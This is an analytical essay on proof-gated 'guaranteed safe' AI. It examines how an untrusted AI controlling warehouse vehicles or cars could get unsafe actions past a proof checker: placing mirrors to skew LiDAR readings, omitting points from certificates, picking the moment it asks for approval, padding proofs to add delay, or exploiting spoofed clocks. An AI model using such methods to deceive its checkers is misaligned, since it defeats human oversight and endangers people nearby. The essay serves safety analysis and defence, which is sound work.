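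Ammann gives a good answer to Dickson's objection, which concerns data that nobody has collected. The warehouse vehicle doesn't need to know what the pallet weighs or carries, only one distance to within 0.2 m. But an adversary who manipulates the data poses a different problem. Missing data widens the set of possible states, so a vehicle with a poor sensor stops early and somebody notices. Manipulated data can leave the set just as narrow but put it in the wrong place. If the pallet is at 1.2 m and the sensor reads 1.8 m, the vehicle has as much data as it would with a correct reading.

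Ammann's most relevant proposal for that problem was made for steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking output. She would require a proof that the AI's solution is correct and is the *only* correct one. The AI can then only give the answer or decline, which limits its influence to one bit. In a warehouse, this would take away the AI's choice of where to put the pallets, and with it much of its power over the scene. The operator would have to write a specification that singles out one place for each pallet, such as the lowest-numbered free bay, and would lose the benefit of the AI's judgement. The AI's influence also grows with repeated decisions. If it can answer or decline twenty times in a row, it has about a million sequences to choose from, though most would be useless to it and a run of refusals should draw a supervisor's attention.

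### Is this the machine in the proof?

Dickson's fifth challenge considers a DNA synthesis machine that comes with a proof of good behaviour. The buyer needs to check that the proof describes the actual machine, because the wiring might differ from the design, or the maker might have left a defect or a back door. An inspector would need the detailed designs and might have to take the machine apart, and that access would create its own security risks. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect anything. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical systems would require intensive and continuous inspection, which he doubts the leading AI companies would accept.

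In her reply, Ammann proposed cryptographic authentication, which can tie a proof to a specified system and show that nobody has altered it since. She agreed that the hardware must also be trustworthy. Omohundro would add trustworthy records of how each component was made and maintained. In the 2026 programme thesis, Ammann still lists among the open challenges how to give an outsider good reason to believe that a proof pertains to the system in question, "and not some other system".

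The same doubt applies to the surroundings, since the real aisle may not match the one in the proof. The machine is the easier case, because the maker can seal it, an inspector can examine it, and a tamper sensor can monitor it afterwards. The aisle changes whenever a pallet moves, and the AI moves the pallets. Dickson's inspector would have to check the aisle before every command, which the range sensor already does. Dickson doesn't take the point that far, but of his five challenges, this one, rather than the one about data, is closest in structure to the sensor argument.

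### A guarantee that needs a monitor

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a Python testing tool used by about a million developers. He attended the workshop that drafted *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* but declined an offer to be a co-author. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he describes four levels: the properties that should always hold, the specification, the program that implements it, and reality. He considers each gap between them a substantial difficulty. He argues that a world model doesn't close the gap between the program and reality. The problem has only "moved", because somebody now has to convince him that the model matches the world. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't.

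Hatfield-Dodds's other objections matter less here. He says model weights are far too large to verify, but neither Ammann nor Omohundro proposes to verify them, since the gatekeeper checks only the model's output. He also thinks that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that he had only ever meant checking sequences against an approved list. Finally, Hatfield-Dodds points out that anyone can turn "tool AI", which answers questions and takes no actions, into an agent by asking it in a loop what to do next. That seems right, and if anything it is a reason to gate the robot's actions.

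His point about moving the problem deserves more credit than the defenders gave it, but moving a problem can also make it smaller. With the gate, the warehouse operator no longer has to ask whether a very complicated AI will ever drive into anything, only whether a range sensor ever overstates a distance by more than 0.2 m, which is much easier to study. The threat modelling that Hatfield-Dodds recommends suits that question well, so his alternative looks more like a missing part of the scheme than a replacement for it.

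He was blunter in a later comment on Ammann's reply. He wrote that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, and about the urgent need for guarantees on powerful AI to argue that it is important, though he allowed that these are often different advocates. He called it "risible" to claim that useful sound overapproximations are within reach. He thought runtime monitoring was an excellent idea, but entirely pointless if anyone believed they had a guarantee.

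That last remark is wrong if taken literally, because the guarantee holds relative to a world model and the monitor is meant to look for signs that the model is wrong. The remark is fair as a complaint about vocabulary, and a researcher who works on guaranteed safe AI said in the same thread that the name is a misnomer if the method is one protective layer among several. The monitor also depends on sensors, so it too can miss a steady error.

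Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody would produce a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. The lock is the eighth project on a list that Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro published in 2024. He predicted that nobody would try, or that the attempt would fail in design or manufacture or produce a lock that could be picked, and he called the project a "beautifully compact crux" for the whole approach. Someone who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* took the other side of the bet. Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless there is a design formally verified to resist mechanical picking and at least three locks built to it. If both exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one of the locks, with the design made public in advance.

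Lockpicking is a small case of the sensor argument. A common kind of lock opens when its pins sit where the right key would put them, and a lockpicker puts them there without the key. A proof that this can't happen has to cover every way of moving the pins, and the people settling the terms soon ran into that difficulty. One asked whether using a custom-built device that did something surprising but non-destructive would count as picking. Another answered that any specification will have holes its writer didn't anticipate, so defining picking is a large part of the work, and an arbiter should judge it afterwards.

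### Self-driving cars, with the attackers set aside

*Proveably safe self driving cars* was meant to show sceptics that provable safety can work in one physical case. It combines three kinds of assurance: a formally verified core for the car's software, sensor failure rates from ordinary reliability engineering, and the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rule for driving. If everyone follows the rules, the car causes accidents only when its sensors are wrong. For the sensors, the post sets aside adversarial attacks and calls the rest of reliability estimation a solved problem.

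Near the end, the post returns to attacks in which vandals disguise a stop sign or paint a car so that sensors fail to recognise it. Its answer is mostly about blame. Nobody faults a human driver for missing a sign that somebody took down, and the law can already deal with the saboteur, who might be charged with attempted murder and would have no insurance cover.

That is reasonable if the saboteur is a stranger at the roadside. But the post also suggests letting an untrusted AI drive the car from inside a box of simple, provable code. It discusses the untrusted AI and the misled sensor a few paragraphs apart, but not whether the AI might mislead the sensor. If the car's own AI picks a route past a misleading object, there may be no saboteur to prosecute. The car would also fail the post's own safety test, which requires that the car's behaviour not cause the harm.

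The post concedes that such guarantees would not stop a strongly superhuman AI from finding devious edge cases or exploiting new physics. Ammann draws a similar boundary. She wants guaranteed safe AI to contain systems that could manipulate people or copy themselves out of a data centre, but not ones that can work out new physical principles on a computer. Misleading the range sensor with a pallet takes no new physics, so if some arrangement of ordinary objects fools the sensor, an AI that Ammann wants to contain could find it.

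### Pieces of the argument, and who supplied them

No published critique appears to combine all five premises of the sensor argument, but the search premise came up in an exchange about bridges. Omohundro had argued that the world's roughly five million bridges rarely fall down because engineers follow design rules and know where the rules apply. He said a formal system could check that a bridge designed by an AI follows the same rules. Another commenter replied that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand, and that somebody who wanted it to collapse could search the designs that obey every rule for one that falls down anyway. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practice would probably fail against powerful adversaries, and said this was why he wanted proofs covering every action open to a specified class of them.

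Someone still has to specify the class. A programmer in the thread could imagine proving that a program behaves as its owner wants, but not that it will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database through a series of ordinary requests. Such a proof would have to account for every way the rest of the world can go wrong. Omohundro came close to the sensor argument when he discussed two assumptions that physicists use without fully deriving them. He wrote that he would add them to the axioms while watching for AIs that can control matter well enough to violate them, which he thought unlikely. That is surely true of assumptions about how gas molecules collide, but turning a pallet sideways takes much less control over matter.

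| Premise | Nearest published remark | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The proof depends on a state estimate | Dickson on starting data | An adversary |
| The AI can influence the scene, the timing or the sensing channel | Tegmark and Omohundro on a hacked camera | The AI's ordinary, approved work as the means |
| Some influence makes a harmful action look safe | *Proveably safe self driving cars* on disguised signs | An attacker who also drives the car |
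| The AI's search will find it | The commenter on bridges | Sensors (the remark is about design rules) |
| Nothing in the proof rules it out | Hatfield-Dodds on the model's match with reality | An AI that exploits the mismatch |

In the SmartVault thought experiment, an AI deceives a camera, but there is no proof or proof checker. Perhaps nobody combined sensor deception with proof-gated action because each side had reasons not to pursue the question. Critics who think a useful model of the world is impossible have little reason to ask what could go wrong with a good one. Defenders mostly pictured attackers who break into a device, and proposed tamper-proof hardware in response. A long dispute over whether known physics covers everyday life, including the freezing point of water, drew the discussion further from sensor manipulation, since even a complete theory of physics would not reveal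 the position of a particular pallet.

### Cheap proofs and the premises they start from

In his fourth challenge, Dickson predicted that AI would give serious help only once it reached superintelligence, which would be too late. He granted that AI would help with proving, but argued that the hard parts are the earlier steps of modelling and specification. Human experts had already put millions of hours into those, so an AI at the level of a human expert would only be like adding more experts.

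Defenders are counting on rapid progress in AI theorem proving. Ammann noted that success rates on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26 to 63 per cent in a year. Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. AI has since surpassed both levels. In November 2026 an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory, and the proof checker Lean has certified the proof, as Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* The speed of AI progress had already changed how defenders spend their money. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He stopped choosing a team to build specialised AI for the programme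 because he now expected general models to acquire many of the needed skills.

In *GSAI Seminar March 2026*, Lummis (2026) announced a talk on benchmarks for AI-assisted verification and warned that the techniques behind the most impressive mathematical proofs do not apply directly to proving things about software. Even so, Dickson's "too late" looks wrong for software, where an AI can draft both the specification and the proof and run the program to see what it does. It looks much more plausible for the physical premises, because a stronger theorem prover can't measure a sensor.

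Making proofs easier to produce therefore does shift the difficulty to their premises. A specialist who took a year to write a proof also spent that year looking at its assumptions. An AI could write ten thousand proofs overnight that all rest on the same 0.2 m figure copied from a data sheet. In her reply to critics, Ammann warns against fully automating the world model, because an AI's mistakes or scheming could enter there. She would have narrow AI systems assist human experts and keep the result simple enough for people to audit. Human attention then becomes the scarce resource, and the experts have to divide it between the assumptions about sensors and everything else in the model.

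A prover that takes little effort to run can help auditors work backwards from an action to the weakest assumption under which it is safe. If a distance sensor reads 2.4 m, for example, a vehicle can safely drive on unless the sensor overstates the distance by more than 0.9 m. At a reading of 1.7 m, the allowance is only 0.2 m. An AI could calculate this for thousands of situations and show the operator which ones depend on a single doubtful figure, so that the operator could slow the vehicle down in those. The tools Ammann wants the programme to build include some that show auditors hidden assumptions and counterexamples. Someone would still have to test a real sensor on many awkward objects to find out whether an error of 0.9 m ever happens.

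Ammann observes that AI coding assistants help attackers find bugs as much as they help defenders fix them, and she hopes that verified software will let defenders leave this contest altogether. That is at least plausible for software, because a proof can permanently rule out a whole class of bugs. But better AI also makes it easier to find scenes that mislead the device, and no theorem about the device's software can prevent those scenes from occurring in the aisle.

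### ARIA's programme and the missing demonstration

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which has run since mid-2024 and ends in 2027, was the obvious place to look for a test. Its original plan included applications in physical systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Late in 2025 it cancelled its £18 million machine-learning strand and put the money into tools for modelling and verification. It then dropped a planned second funding call for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. According to Ammann's programme page, the first-phase projects will run to their scheduled end and a few may get extensions.

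The programme now puts cybersecurity ahead of physical applications. According to the page, the physical applications were meant to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than a general chat service. That made sense if dangerous general-purpose AI might stay off the open market, but the programme now regards this hypothesis as false. One funding track is for building and verifying critical components, and another is for attacking them. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the first track as still open to applications. Dalrymple, who has moved from director to technical adviser, told ARIA that his leading candidate for a proof of concept was a verified firewall for the internet connections on which power grids, water systems and air traffic control now depend.

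This is a sensible response to a rise in AI-driven hacking, and a verified firewall would be worth having. But we will learn very little from it about the sensing premise, because a firewall's input is already digital. It can examine the packet itself and doesn't have to estimate where anything is. Ammann still lists robots, aircraft and water treatment as possible later applications, but the programme has about a year left.

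Both sides have cited physical examples. In HACMS, an American military research programme, verified software components withstood sustained attack on real vehicles, including a helicopter with people on board. The guarantee concerned the software. A commenter on Dickson's essay offered ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, as evidence that formal verification of physical systems is already mature. Another commenter read the verification paper and found that the proof covered a subset of the problem and assumed that the aircraft respond correctly and have no mechanical faults. Neither example involves an AI that submits proofs and also influences the sensor inputs. Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a physical device that acts only on checked proofs while an adversary tries to manipulate its sensor inputs.

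## Arranging the physical scene so that accurate readings mislead

A laser range sensor measures how long a pulse of light takes to return and converts that time into a distance, assuming that the light went straight out and straight back. If the pulse hits a mirror on the way, the sensor can time it perfectly and still give the wrong distance. The sensor works and its data are authentic, but the object somebody put in front of it makes the inference from the reading to the physical situation false. An AI that moves pallets around a warehouse could violate the sensing premise in this way without any access to the sensor.

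### A checker that accepts evidence from an untrusted controller

The closest existing design to a proof-gated vehicle is probably *Certified Control*, which Daniel Jackson and colleagues developed for self-driving cars and described in full in 2021. The car has a large main controller, which may contain neural networks that nobody can verify, and a tiny checker that can stop it. The controller sends the checker a certificate containing the proposed action, selected sensor readings that the sensor has signed cryptographically, and sometimes an interpretation, such as where the lane lines are. The designers prove once, in advance, that any certificate that passes certain checks implies a clear path. The checker then applies those checks each time, so the controller does not have to write a new proof for every action.

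Snow shows why the controller and the checker do separate jobs. The car's LiDAR, a laser scanner that sends out many beams and records a point for each return, picks up nearby snowflakes as well as obstacles. A crude rule, such as braking when more than a tenth of the points are close, may stop the car for heavy snow and still miss a motorcycle that fills less than a tenth of the view. Software that reliably separates snow from motorcycles is too complicated to verify. So the controller filters the snow out of the certificate, and the checker confirms only that the remaining points are good enough evidence.

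To let the car continue straight ahead, the checker looks at three properties of the points:

- Distance: every point lies at or beyond the car's stopping distance.
- Spread: the points reach across the lane from edge to edge and from bottom to top.
- Density: no gap between neighbouring points is wider or taller than a set limit.

Each point counts as evidence that light travelled freely from the sensor to that spot. An obstacle larger than the permitted gaps and within the stopping distance would block the light to at least one point, and the sensor would have reported a shorter distance. Since every point passed the distance check, there is no such obstacle. The team checked the geometry with an automatic theorem prover, for up to about a hundred points, and proved by hand that the checker's code does what its specification requires.

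The published proof is by contradiction. If the obstacle existed, the forward distance of some point "would be incorrect". The proof rules this out by again assuming the sensing premise, that the sensor is accurate.

The team tested the design on a one-tenth-scale model racing car. When confetti fell in front of the car to simulate snow, with enough clear space behind the confetti, the checker accepted the certificates. The team then hung plastic cables in the car's path to represent fallen branches, and altered the controller so that it wrongly discarded the sensor points on the cables. This left a gap in the certificate, and the checker rejected it. The checker had 32 lines of code and the controller had 2,162, most of them in two software libraries. There are no success rates for these tests, so they are best read as a demonstration. They are still valuable because they show that a very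 small program can detect when a large one overlooks an obstacle that the sensor has correctly recorded.

### What a signature secures

*Certified Control* claims that even a malicious agent could not get the checker to accept an unsafe situation as safe. It argues that the controller can't fake readings because it can only select from those the sensor has signed.

But a signature verifies only where a reading came from and that it hasn't been altered. It doesn't verify that the light used to produce the reading took a straight path through the aisle.

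| What the AI does | Does the signature expose it? | Do the other checks expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a distance from 1.2 m to 1.8 m | Yes | Not needed |
| Invents a point | Yes | Not needed |
| Leaves out the points on an obstacle | No | Yes, if this leaves too large a gap |
| Brings a mirror into the sensor's view | No | Not if the reflected points are distant and dense enough |

The team's tests against malicious controllers covered only the handling of data. The LiDAR experiments did not yet include signatures, though the team timed several signature schemes, the fastest of which could sign and verify 100 points in 1.4 milliseconds. A camera version, which checks whether the controller has found the lane lines, did include signatures. The team tested it against four malicious controllers. One proposed wrong lane lines, one altered the image or its timestamp, one sent old images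 and one sent nothing. The system detected all four, but none of them could influence the road in front of the camera.

Another experiment in the same paper did change the road, although the team didn't present it as an attack. A car running Tesla's Autopilot had nearly driven into a concrete barrier, presumably because sunlight reflected along the barrier looked like a lane line. To imitate this, the team stuck one strip of tape to the floor and another to a raised platform, so that from the camera's position they looked like an ordinary pair of lane lines. They found that a purely visual check would have passed cases like this one, but they caught it by adding LiDAR points, which showed that one line was not on the ground. The camera's image of the tape was authentic and would have carried a valid signature.

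The claim about malicious agents is therefore right if the agent can only handle data. The team may have meant only that, since they say the sensors are still among the parts that must be trusted for the guarantee to hold. If the agent can also change what is in front of the sensors, the claim doesn't follow, and the raised tape is a small counterexample for cameras.

### The power to leave readings out

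Letting the controller choose which readings to send keeps the checker small, but a hostile AI could then leave out readings that the checker would have received in a whole scan.

The guarantee covers only obstacles that exceed the permitted gap in both width and height. The team admits that a certificate could be valid even with a tall, very thin object, or an inclined one, in the lane. Thin horizontal objects are a particular problem because the LiDAR scans at fixed heights and can't place its rows closer together. If the permitted gap is 10 cm and a steel rod 5 cm thick stands upright in the lane, a full scan would probably include a few points on the rod, and the distance check would fail. But a controller that selects the points can leave these out, as it would for snow, and the certificate passes. The team says that such limits weaken the safety property without making it less credible,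 which is fair when obstacles turn up by chance. An AI that also places the objects, however, can choose ones the guarantee doesn't cover.

The published code also takes the permitted gaps, the lane edges and the stopping distance from the certificate. The paper calls the gaps constants, so the team presumably expected the designer to fix them. If the controller were hostile, the checker would have to store all these values itself or get them from a trusted source. Otherwise the danger would be the same as if the AI chose the theorem. It could declare a permitted gap as wide as the lane, and the checker would correctly verify a guarantee that rules nothing out.

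The controller can also hide clues by choosing which readings to submit. A full scan of a mirror in the aisle would normally include some returns from its edges, perhaps a frame, and often a bright glint. If these are narrow enough to fit in the permitted gaps, the controller can leave them out and submit only the points that the mirror reflects. *Certified Control* suggests an alternative in which the certificate only specifies where to look, and the checker fetches those readings itself. That would make forgery harder still, but the AI would still choose which areas to leave out.

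### Mirrors in front of real sensors

Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, tested how flat mirrors affect the LiDAR on the roof of a full-sized car. In one set of trials, they stood a half-metre-tall traffic cone 4 m in front of the parked car and placed a 60 by 40 cm mirror between the two. They did two ten-second runs at each of four mirror angles. The cone vanished from the scan at every angle, and Autoware, the car's open-source driving software, marked the cone's position as free space.

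An ordinary board would also have hidden the cone, but it would have appeared in the map as an obstacle. The mirror reflected the beams to the ground, and they came back with plausible distances, so neither the mirror nor the cone appeared. This error is dangerous because the map shows clear space where there is an obstacle. The evidence is thin because the test used one small object and a stationary car, and the team never let the car drive itself toward the hidden cone.

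About $60 worth of mirror tiles at the corner of a junction caused an approaching vehicle's LiDAR to record a cluster of points where nothing stood. Autoware, the vehicle's driving software, identified the cluster as a car, with up to 74 per cent confidence, and stopped the vehicle. A needless stop that is harmless in a warehouse may cause harm on a road. In *MirrorGuard*, Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) simulated the same attack with a second car following, and the second car ran into the first in all five runs.

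The phantom was less convincing than the 74 per cent suggests. When Bouferroum and colleagues ran the same type of detector on nine recordings of the original drives, it labelled the phantom a car in only 13 of 216 scans. But Autoware also stops for obstacles it can't identify, and with the largest mirror, the phantom was close enough to the car's path in 41 of 85 scans to risk causing a stop.

Some LiDARs give their pulses a recognisable pattern and reject light that doesn't carry it. This protects against an attacker with a laser by authenticating the light itself, before there are any data to sign. In *MirrorDrift*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) tested such a sensor on an electric wheelchair, using three programs that work out a vehicle's position by matching successive scans. They swung a full-length mirror beside the route. The sensor accepted the reflected pulses because they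 were its own, and the estimated positions were off by an average of 3.5 m, 4.8 m and 6.0 m, depending on the program.

The same study bears on whether an AI could find a misleading scene. Nagata and colleagues had an optimisation program search in simulation for the mirror position that caused the most error. The program had no access to the vehicle's software, but after 300 rounds it found a position that caused about six times as much error as random placement. That position also misled a real sensor outdoors, where the errors were larger than in simulation, partly because the real sensor was a different model. They didn't test random positions outdoors, so the benefit of searching is known only from the simulation.

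Mirrors are easier to simulate than specially shaped objects because they obey simple geometry. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, optimised shapes that sit on a car's roof and keep neural networks from detecting the car. On recorded driving data, the best shapes cut the accuracy of one network by 44 per cent and that of another by 17 per cent, while a plain sphere cut them by 26 and 10 per cent. Shapes optimised against one of the networks that were harder to fool did no better than the sphere against the easiest one. The team 3D-printed one object and fooled a real LiDAR system with it, but left physical trials out of their standard procedure because of the cost and complexity. *OBJVanish* (2025) likewise found that varying a single object did not work across detectors, although combinations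 of objects could hide people from several detectors, in simulation and in real-world tests.

Much of the research on fooling LiDAR is of this second kind, but it matters less for a certificate checker because the shapes fool the neural network that interprets the points. The sensor still records points on the car and the object at the right distances, and a check like the one in *Certified Control* does not use a neural network. If the controller submits those points, the distance check fails, and if it omits them, the density check should fail. Mirrors are a more serious problem because they make the measured distances wrong.

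### A mirror in the warehouse aisle

When a sensor's beam hits a mirror, the sensor reports the distance to the mirror plus the distance from the mirror to whatever the beam hits next. Suppose the warehouse pallet is 1.2 m from the vehicle and carries a flat, mirror-like panel, angled so that the beam reflects to a rack 0.6 m away at the side of the aisle. The sensor then reports 1.8 m. The proof is still valid, but it covers only distances from 1.6 m to 2.0 m, and the true distance is 1.2 m.

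A monitor that checks for jumps in the readings would also miss this error, because the error is steady. The vehicle drives along the line of its own beam, so the beam keeps hitting the same spot on the panel and then the same spot on the rack, and the extra 0.6 m stays constant. If we ignore the sensor's own error, the checker would keep releasing the drive command until the pallet was only 1.1 m away. The vehicle needs 1.5 m to stop, so it would hit the pallet at about 1.3 m/s.

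This calculation assumes a single beam and a conveniently placed rack. A scanning LiDAR is harder to mislead, because its beams strike the panel at different angles and then travel different distances. To pass a density check, the reflected points would have to fill nearly the whole area that the pallet covers and all appear beyond the stopping distance. The mirror that hid the traffic cone was larger than the cone, so hiding a loaded pallet would need a much larger mirror.

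*Certified Control* also makes the attack harder by requiring positive evidence. If the panel only sent the light away, the missing returns would leave a gap in the certificate and the checker would reject it. The light has to return to the sensor, and two reflections weaken it on the way. In the recordings that Bouferroum and colleagues analysed, the phantom was only about 15 per cent as bright as its surroundings. Nobody appears to have tested a mirror against a certificate checker, so it is unknown whether one could satisfy all three checks.

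### What physical staging cannot do

Defenders can reply that physics limits the false readings an attacker can produce by arranging objects. A flat mirror can never make a measured distance shorter than the distance to the mirror. Every reflected point must lie on a line through the mirror's surface, and an opaque mirror should block all direct returns from behind it. Bouferroum and colleagues built a filter on these constraints, which removed 96 per cent of the phantom's points from the nine real recordings and left more than 99.99 per cent of all other points alone. They also considered an attacker who knows exactly how the filter works. Doubling the phantom's brightness on the recordings lowered the share of its points that the filter removed to 89 per cent, and the car never stopped for the brighter phantom in ten simulated drives.

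This is encouraging for anyone who wants to model the scene's optics and include them in the proof, but the filter handles only phantoms added by a fixed, flat mirror. Its stated scope excludes curved mirrors, moving mirrors, bad weather and hidden objects, and the argument against proof-gated action depends on hidden objects. The filter also reads the whole scan, compares several scans in a row and has 55 design parameters, so it would be much harder to verify than a 32-line checker. It delivers suspicious points to the driving software 0.6 s later than the rest, and the warehouse vehicle travels 1.2 m in that time.

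Distance and angle also limit an attacker. In the phantom trials, Yahia and colleagues found that the false points appeared only within a range of distances that depended on the mirror's angle and size. At the shallowest angle, the smallest mirror produced at most 25 false points per scan and the largest more than 400. They drove at no more than 8 km/h, in dry weather, with one family of LiDAR. Nagata and colleagues found that a well-chosen mirror position lost most of its advantage when the mirror was more than 3 m from the route. They had to know the route beforehand, and because of the wind they moved the mirror by hand instead of with the motor they had built.

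Several of these difficulties would be smaller indoors. A warehouse has no wind, its aisles are narrow, and the AI chooses the route. The AI wouldn't need perfect aim, since in simulation the optimised mirror still beat random placement when it was up to half a metre and five degrees out of position. Materials are a more serious obstacle, because the AI can use only what the warehouse stocks, and the mirrors in the cone trials were clean, flat, silver-backed glass. Polished sheet metal or mirrored wardrobe doors might work, but a warehouse full of cardboard boxes may contain nothing suitable. A supervisor would also probably notice a large mirror standing in an aisle, unless it was part of an ordinary delivery. A second sensor that works on a different principle might not share the error.

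An AI could not make the range sensor report whatever it liked, but the argument needs only one steady overstatement of half a metre in a place where it causes a collision. The physics and the cone trials make this quite plausible for a single laser sensor and a suitable mirror, though it is much less plausible for a dense scan of a large obstacle in a warehouse without mirrors. An operator can make it considerably less likely by keeping mirror-like goods wrapped or out of the aisles, provided that somebody other than the AI checks that this has been done. Even a suitable mirror works only while the vehicle is in the right range of positions, so the AI also has to get its command approved at the right moment.

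## Choosing the moment: stale readings and sequences of approved actions

A reading can be accurate when the sensor takes it and out of date by the time the device acts on it. The vehicle keeps moving while the reading travels to the AI, the AI writes the proof, the checker verifies it and the motors respond.

### A correct reading that is 0.3 s old

Suppose the pallet is exactly 1.7 m away and the sensor reports 1.7 m, the lowest reading that passes. The data link takes 0.02 s, the AI spends 0.2 s on the proof and the checker needs 0.08 s, so the reading is 0.3 s old when the checker releases the command. At 2 m/s, the vehicle has covered 0.6 m in that time. The pallet is now 1.1 m away, but the vehicle needs 1.5 m to stop, so it hits the pallet at about 1.3 m/s.

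The proof assumed that the brakes would engage within 0.25 s of the reading. Here they engage after 0.55 s, because the device starts counting only when the checker releases the command. The sensing premise concerns the state at the moment of action, so it fails even though nobody has falsified anything. By then the true distance is 1.1 m, outside the estimated range of 1.5 m to 1.9 m.

The obvious repair is to add the distance travelled to the requirement. If d is the age of the reading at release, the lowest reading that passes becomes

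v·d + v·t + v²/(2a) + 0.2 = 0.6 + 0.5 + 1.0 + 0.2 = 2.3 m

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved a more general version with a theorem prover. They use a single upper bound for the total delay from the sensors, computation and actuators. They point out that the robot would not be safe without such a bound, because its control program might never run. The robot also needs more clearance if it may speed up during the delay. By their formula, a vehicle free to accelerate at 1 m/s² during a delay of 0.25 s needs 1.8 m of clearance instead of 1.5 m.

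The repair therefore needs a clock that the checker can trust to tell how old the reading is. It also needs a limit on the delay after the check, since a command may wait in a queue before it reaches the motors. The motor controller has to discard late commands and brake on its own, so it needs a reliable timer too.

### Time of check to time of use

In computer security, this is called a *time-of-check to time-of-use fault*. *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification* (Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues) quotes a 1974 description in which someone deliberately changes a variable between a validity check and the operation that depends on it. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) gives two conditions for exploiting such a fault. The program must leave an interval between check and use, and the attacker must be able, during that interval,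 to change what the check established. One of the paper's examples is a mail program that checked whether a user's mailbox was an ordinary file and then added a letter to it with full system privileges. Between those two steps, the user could replace the mailbox with a link to the system's password file.

A physical device always leaves an interval between the check and the use, and the vehicle's own motion changes the distance in that time even without an attacker. Programmers can sometimes avoid the problem by tying the check and the use to the same object. Once a Unix program has opened a file, it holds a descriptor that keeps pointing to that file whatever happens to the file's name. An aisle has no equivalent, and the closest substitute, a locked gate at each end, stops anyone else from using the aisle.

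Repeating a check adds little protection if the attacker can win almost every race against it. Tsafrir and colleagues recount that two researchers proposed in 2004 that an attacker should have to win the race K times in a row. If the chance of winning once is p, the chance of winning every time is pᴷ, which shrinks quickly as K grows unless p is close to 1. A year later, another team brought p close to 1 by slowing the checking program down and following its progress. Tsafrir and colleagues then built a version that withstands this attack. The 2004 defence made the same mistake as a designer who relies on a sensor's average error rate against an adversary.

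AI agents that work only with software have the fault too. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes agents that check something, such as a calendar, in one step and act on it in the next, and offers 66 tasks for testing them. According to the review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the defences in that study reduced the share of runs with such a fault from 12 to 8 per cent. Two thirds of the faulty runs therefore remained, even though the state in this setting is entirely digital.

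### Asking at the right moment and slowing the proof

An AI can exploit the interval without altering a sensor reading, by choosing when to ask for permission. The warehouse proof assumes that anything in the aisle stays still. The AI could ask while a forklift is stationary but about to drive toward the vehicle. If the forklift then approaches at 1 m/s, the vehicle would have needed a reading of 2.95 m instead of 1.7 m. An AI that also schedules the forklifts could arrange this situation instead of waiting for it.

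How much timing matters depends heavily on the process. In *CPS*, Krotofil, Cárdenas and colleagues (2014) simulated a chemical plant and an attacker who cannot alter readings but can block a sensor's updates, so the controller keeps using the last genuine value. When the attacker chose the best possible moment, blocking the most sensitive sensor forced the plant to shut down after 39 minutes. Other sensors took up to 22 hours, and some never forced a shutdown. Freezing the reactor pressure reading at a low point made the plant unsafe, while freezing it at a high point did not.

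The attacker in this study has to decide without knowing whether a better moment is coming. One rule was to watch for a little over a third of the available time and then take the first value more extreme than any so far. This rule missed the best value by 14 per cent on average, and in 38 per cent of runs no more extreme value appeared after the watching period. An AI that runs the plant would probably do better, because it causes many of the fluctuations itself.

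The AI can also lengthen the interval by padding a valid proof with needless steps that the checker has to verify. If the checker shares a processor with other programs, the AI may be able to delay it without padding the proof. The survey *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) cites an attack in which tasks without special privileges disturbed the timing of control loops until drones and autonomous vehicles lost control.

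A separate processor for the checker and a hard limit on proof length would help, but proving in advance is better still. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that an operating system could remember which proofs it has checked, so that it verifies each program only once. For the vehicle, the AI could prove once that driving on is safe for every combination of reading and age that satisfies the inequality above. The checker would then only have to insert the current numbers, which takes microseconds, and padding the proof would gain the AI nothing. The checker must not store its verdict on a particular reading, because a proof about a pallet at 2.4 m remains valid after the vehicle's distance from the pallet has changed.

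### Clocks the checker can trust

The simplest way to find a reading's age is to subtract the sensor's timestamp from the time on the checker's clock. But if the sensor's clock is 0.3 s ahead, a reading that is 0.3 s old looks new. The repair therefore replaces an assumption about distance with the assumption that the two clocks agree.

*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) examines an attacker who has taken over one of a car's control units and sends genuine sensor data with forged timestamps. The car's software then combines camera and laser data from different moments, which disrupts its perception. The study used an automotive network testbed and a driving simulator. A signature that covers the timestamp exposes this forgery, and the camera checker in *Certified Control* caught a controller that altered timestamps. But a signature can't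 reveal a false timestamp if the clock was already wrong when the sensor signed the data.

The best measurements of such an error come from electricity grids. Operators use phasor measurement units, which usually take their time from GPS, to compare electrical waves at distant points. Shepard, Humphreys and Fansler (2012), in *Evaluation of the vulnerability of phasor measurement units to GPS spoofing attacks*, showed that counterfeit satellite signals can shift these units' clocks, and that an error of a few tens of microseconds violates the industry standard. Kim, Noh and colleagues, in *Revisiting GPS Spoofing in Phasor Measurement*, then tested such an attack on commercial equipment. When they used the time shifts proposed in earlier studies, the receiver stopped following the satellite signal and the equipment marked its data as invalid. A gradual shift set off no alarm, and after 12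 hours the time was wrong by 500 microseconds. They estimate that within 70 hours the error could make the grid's protection system detect a fault that isn't there.

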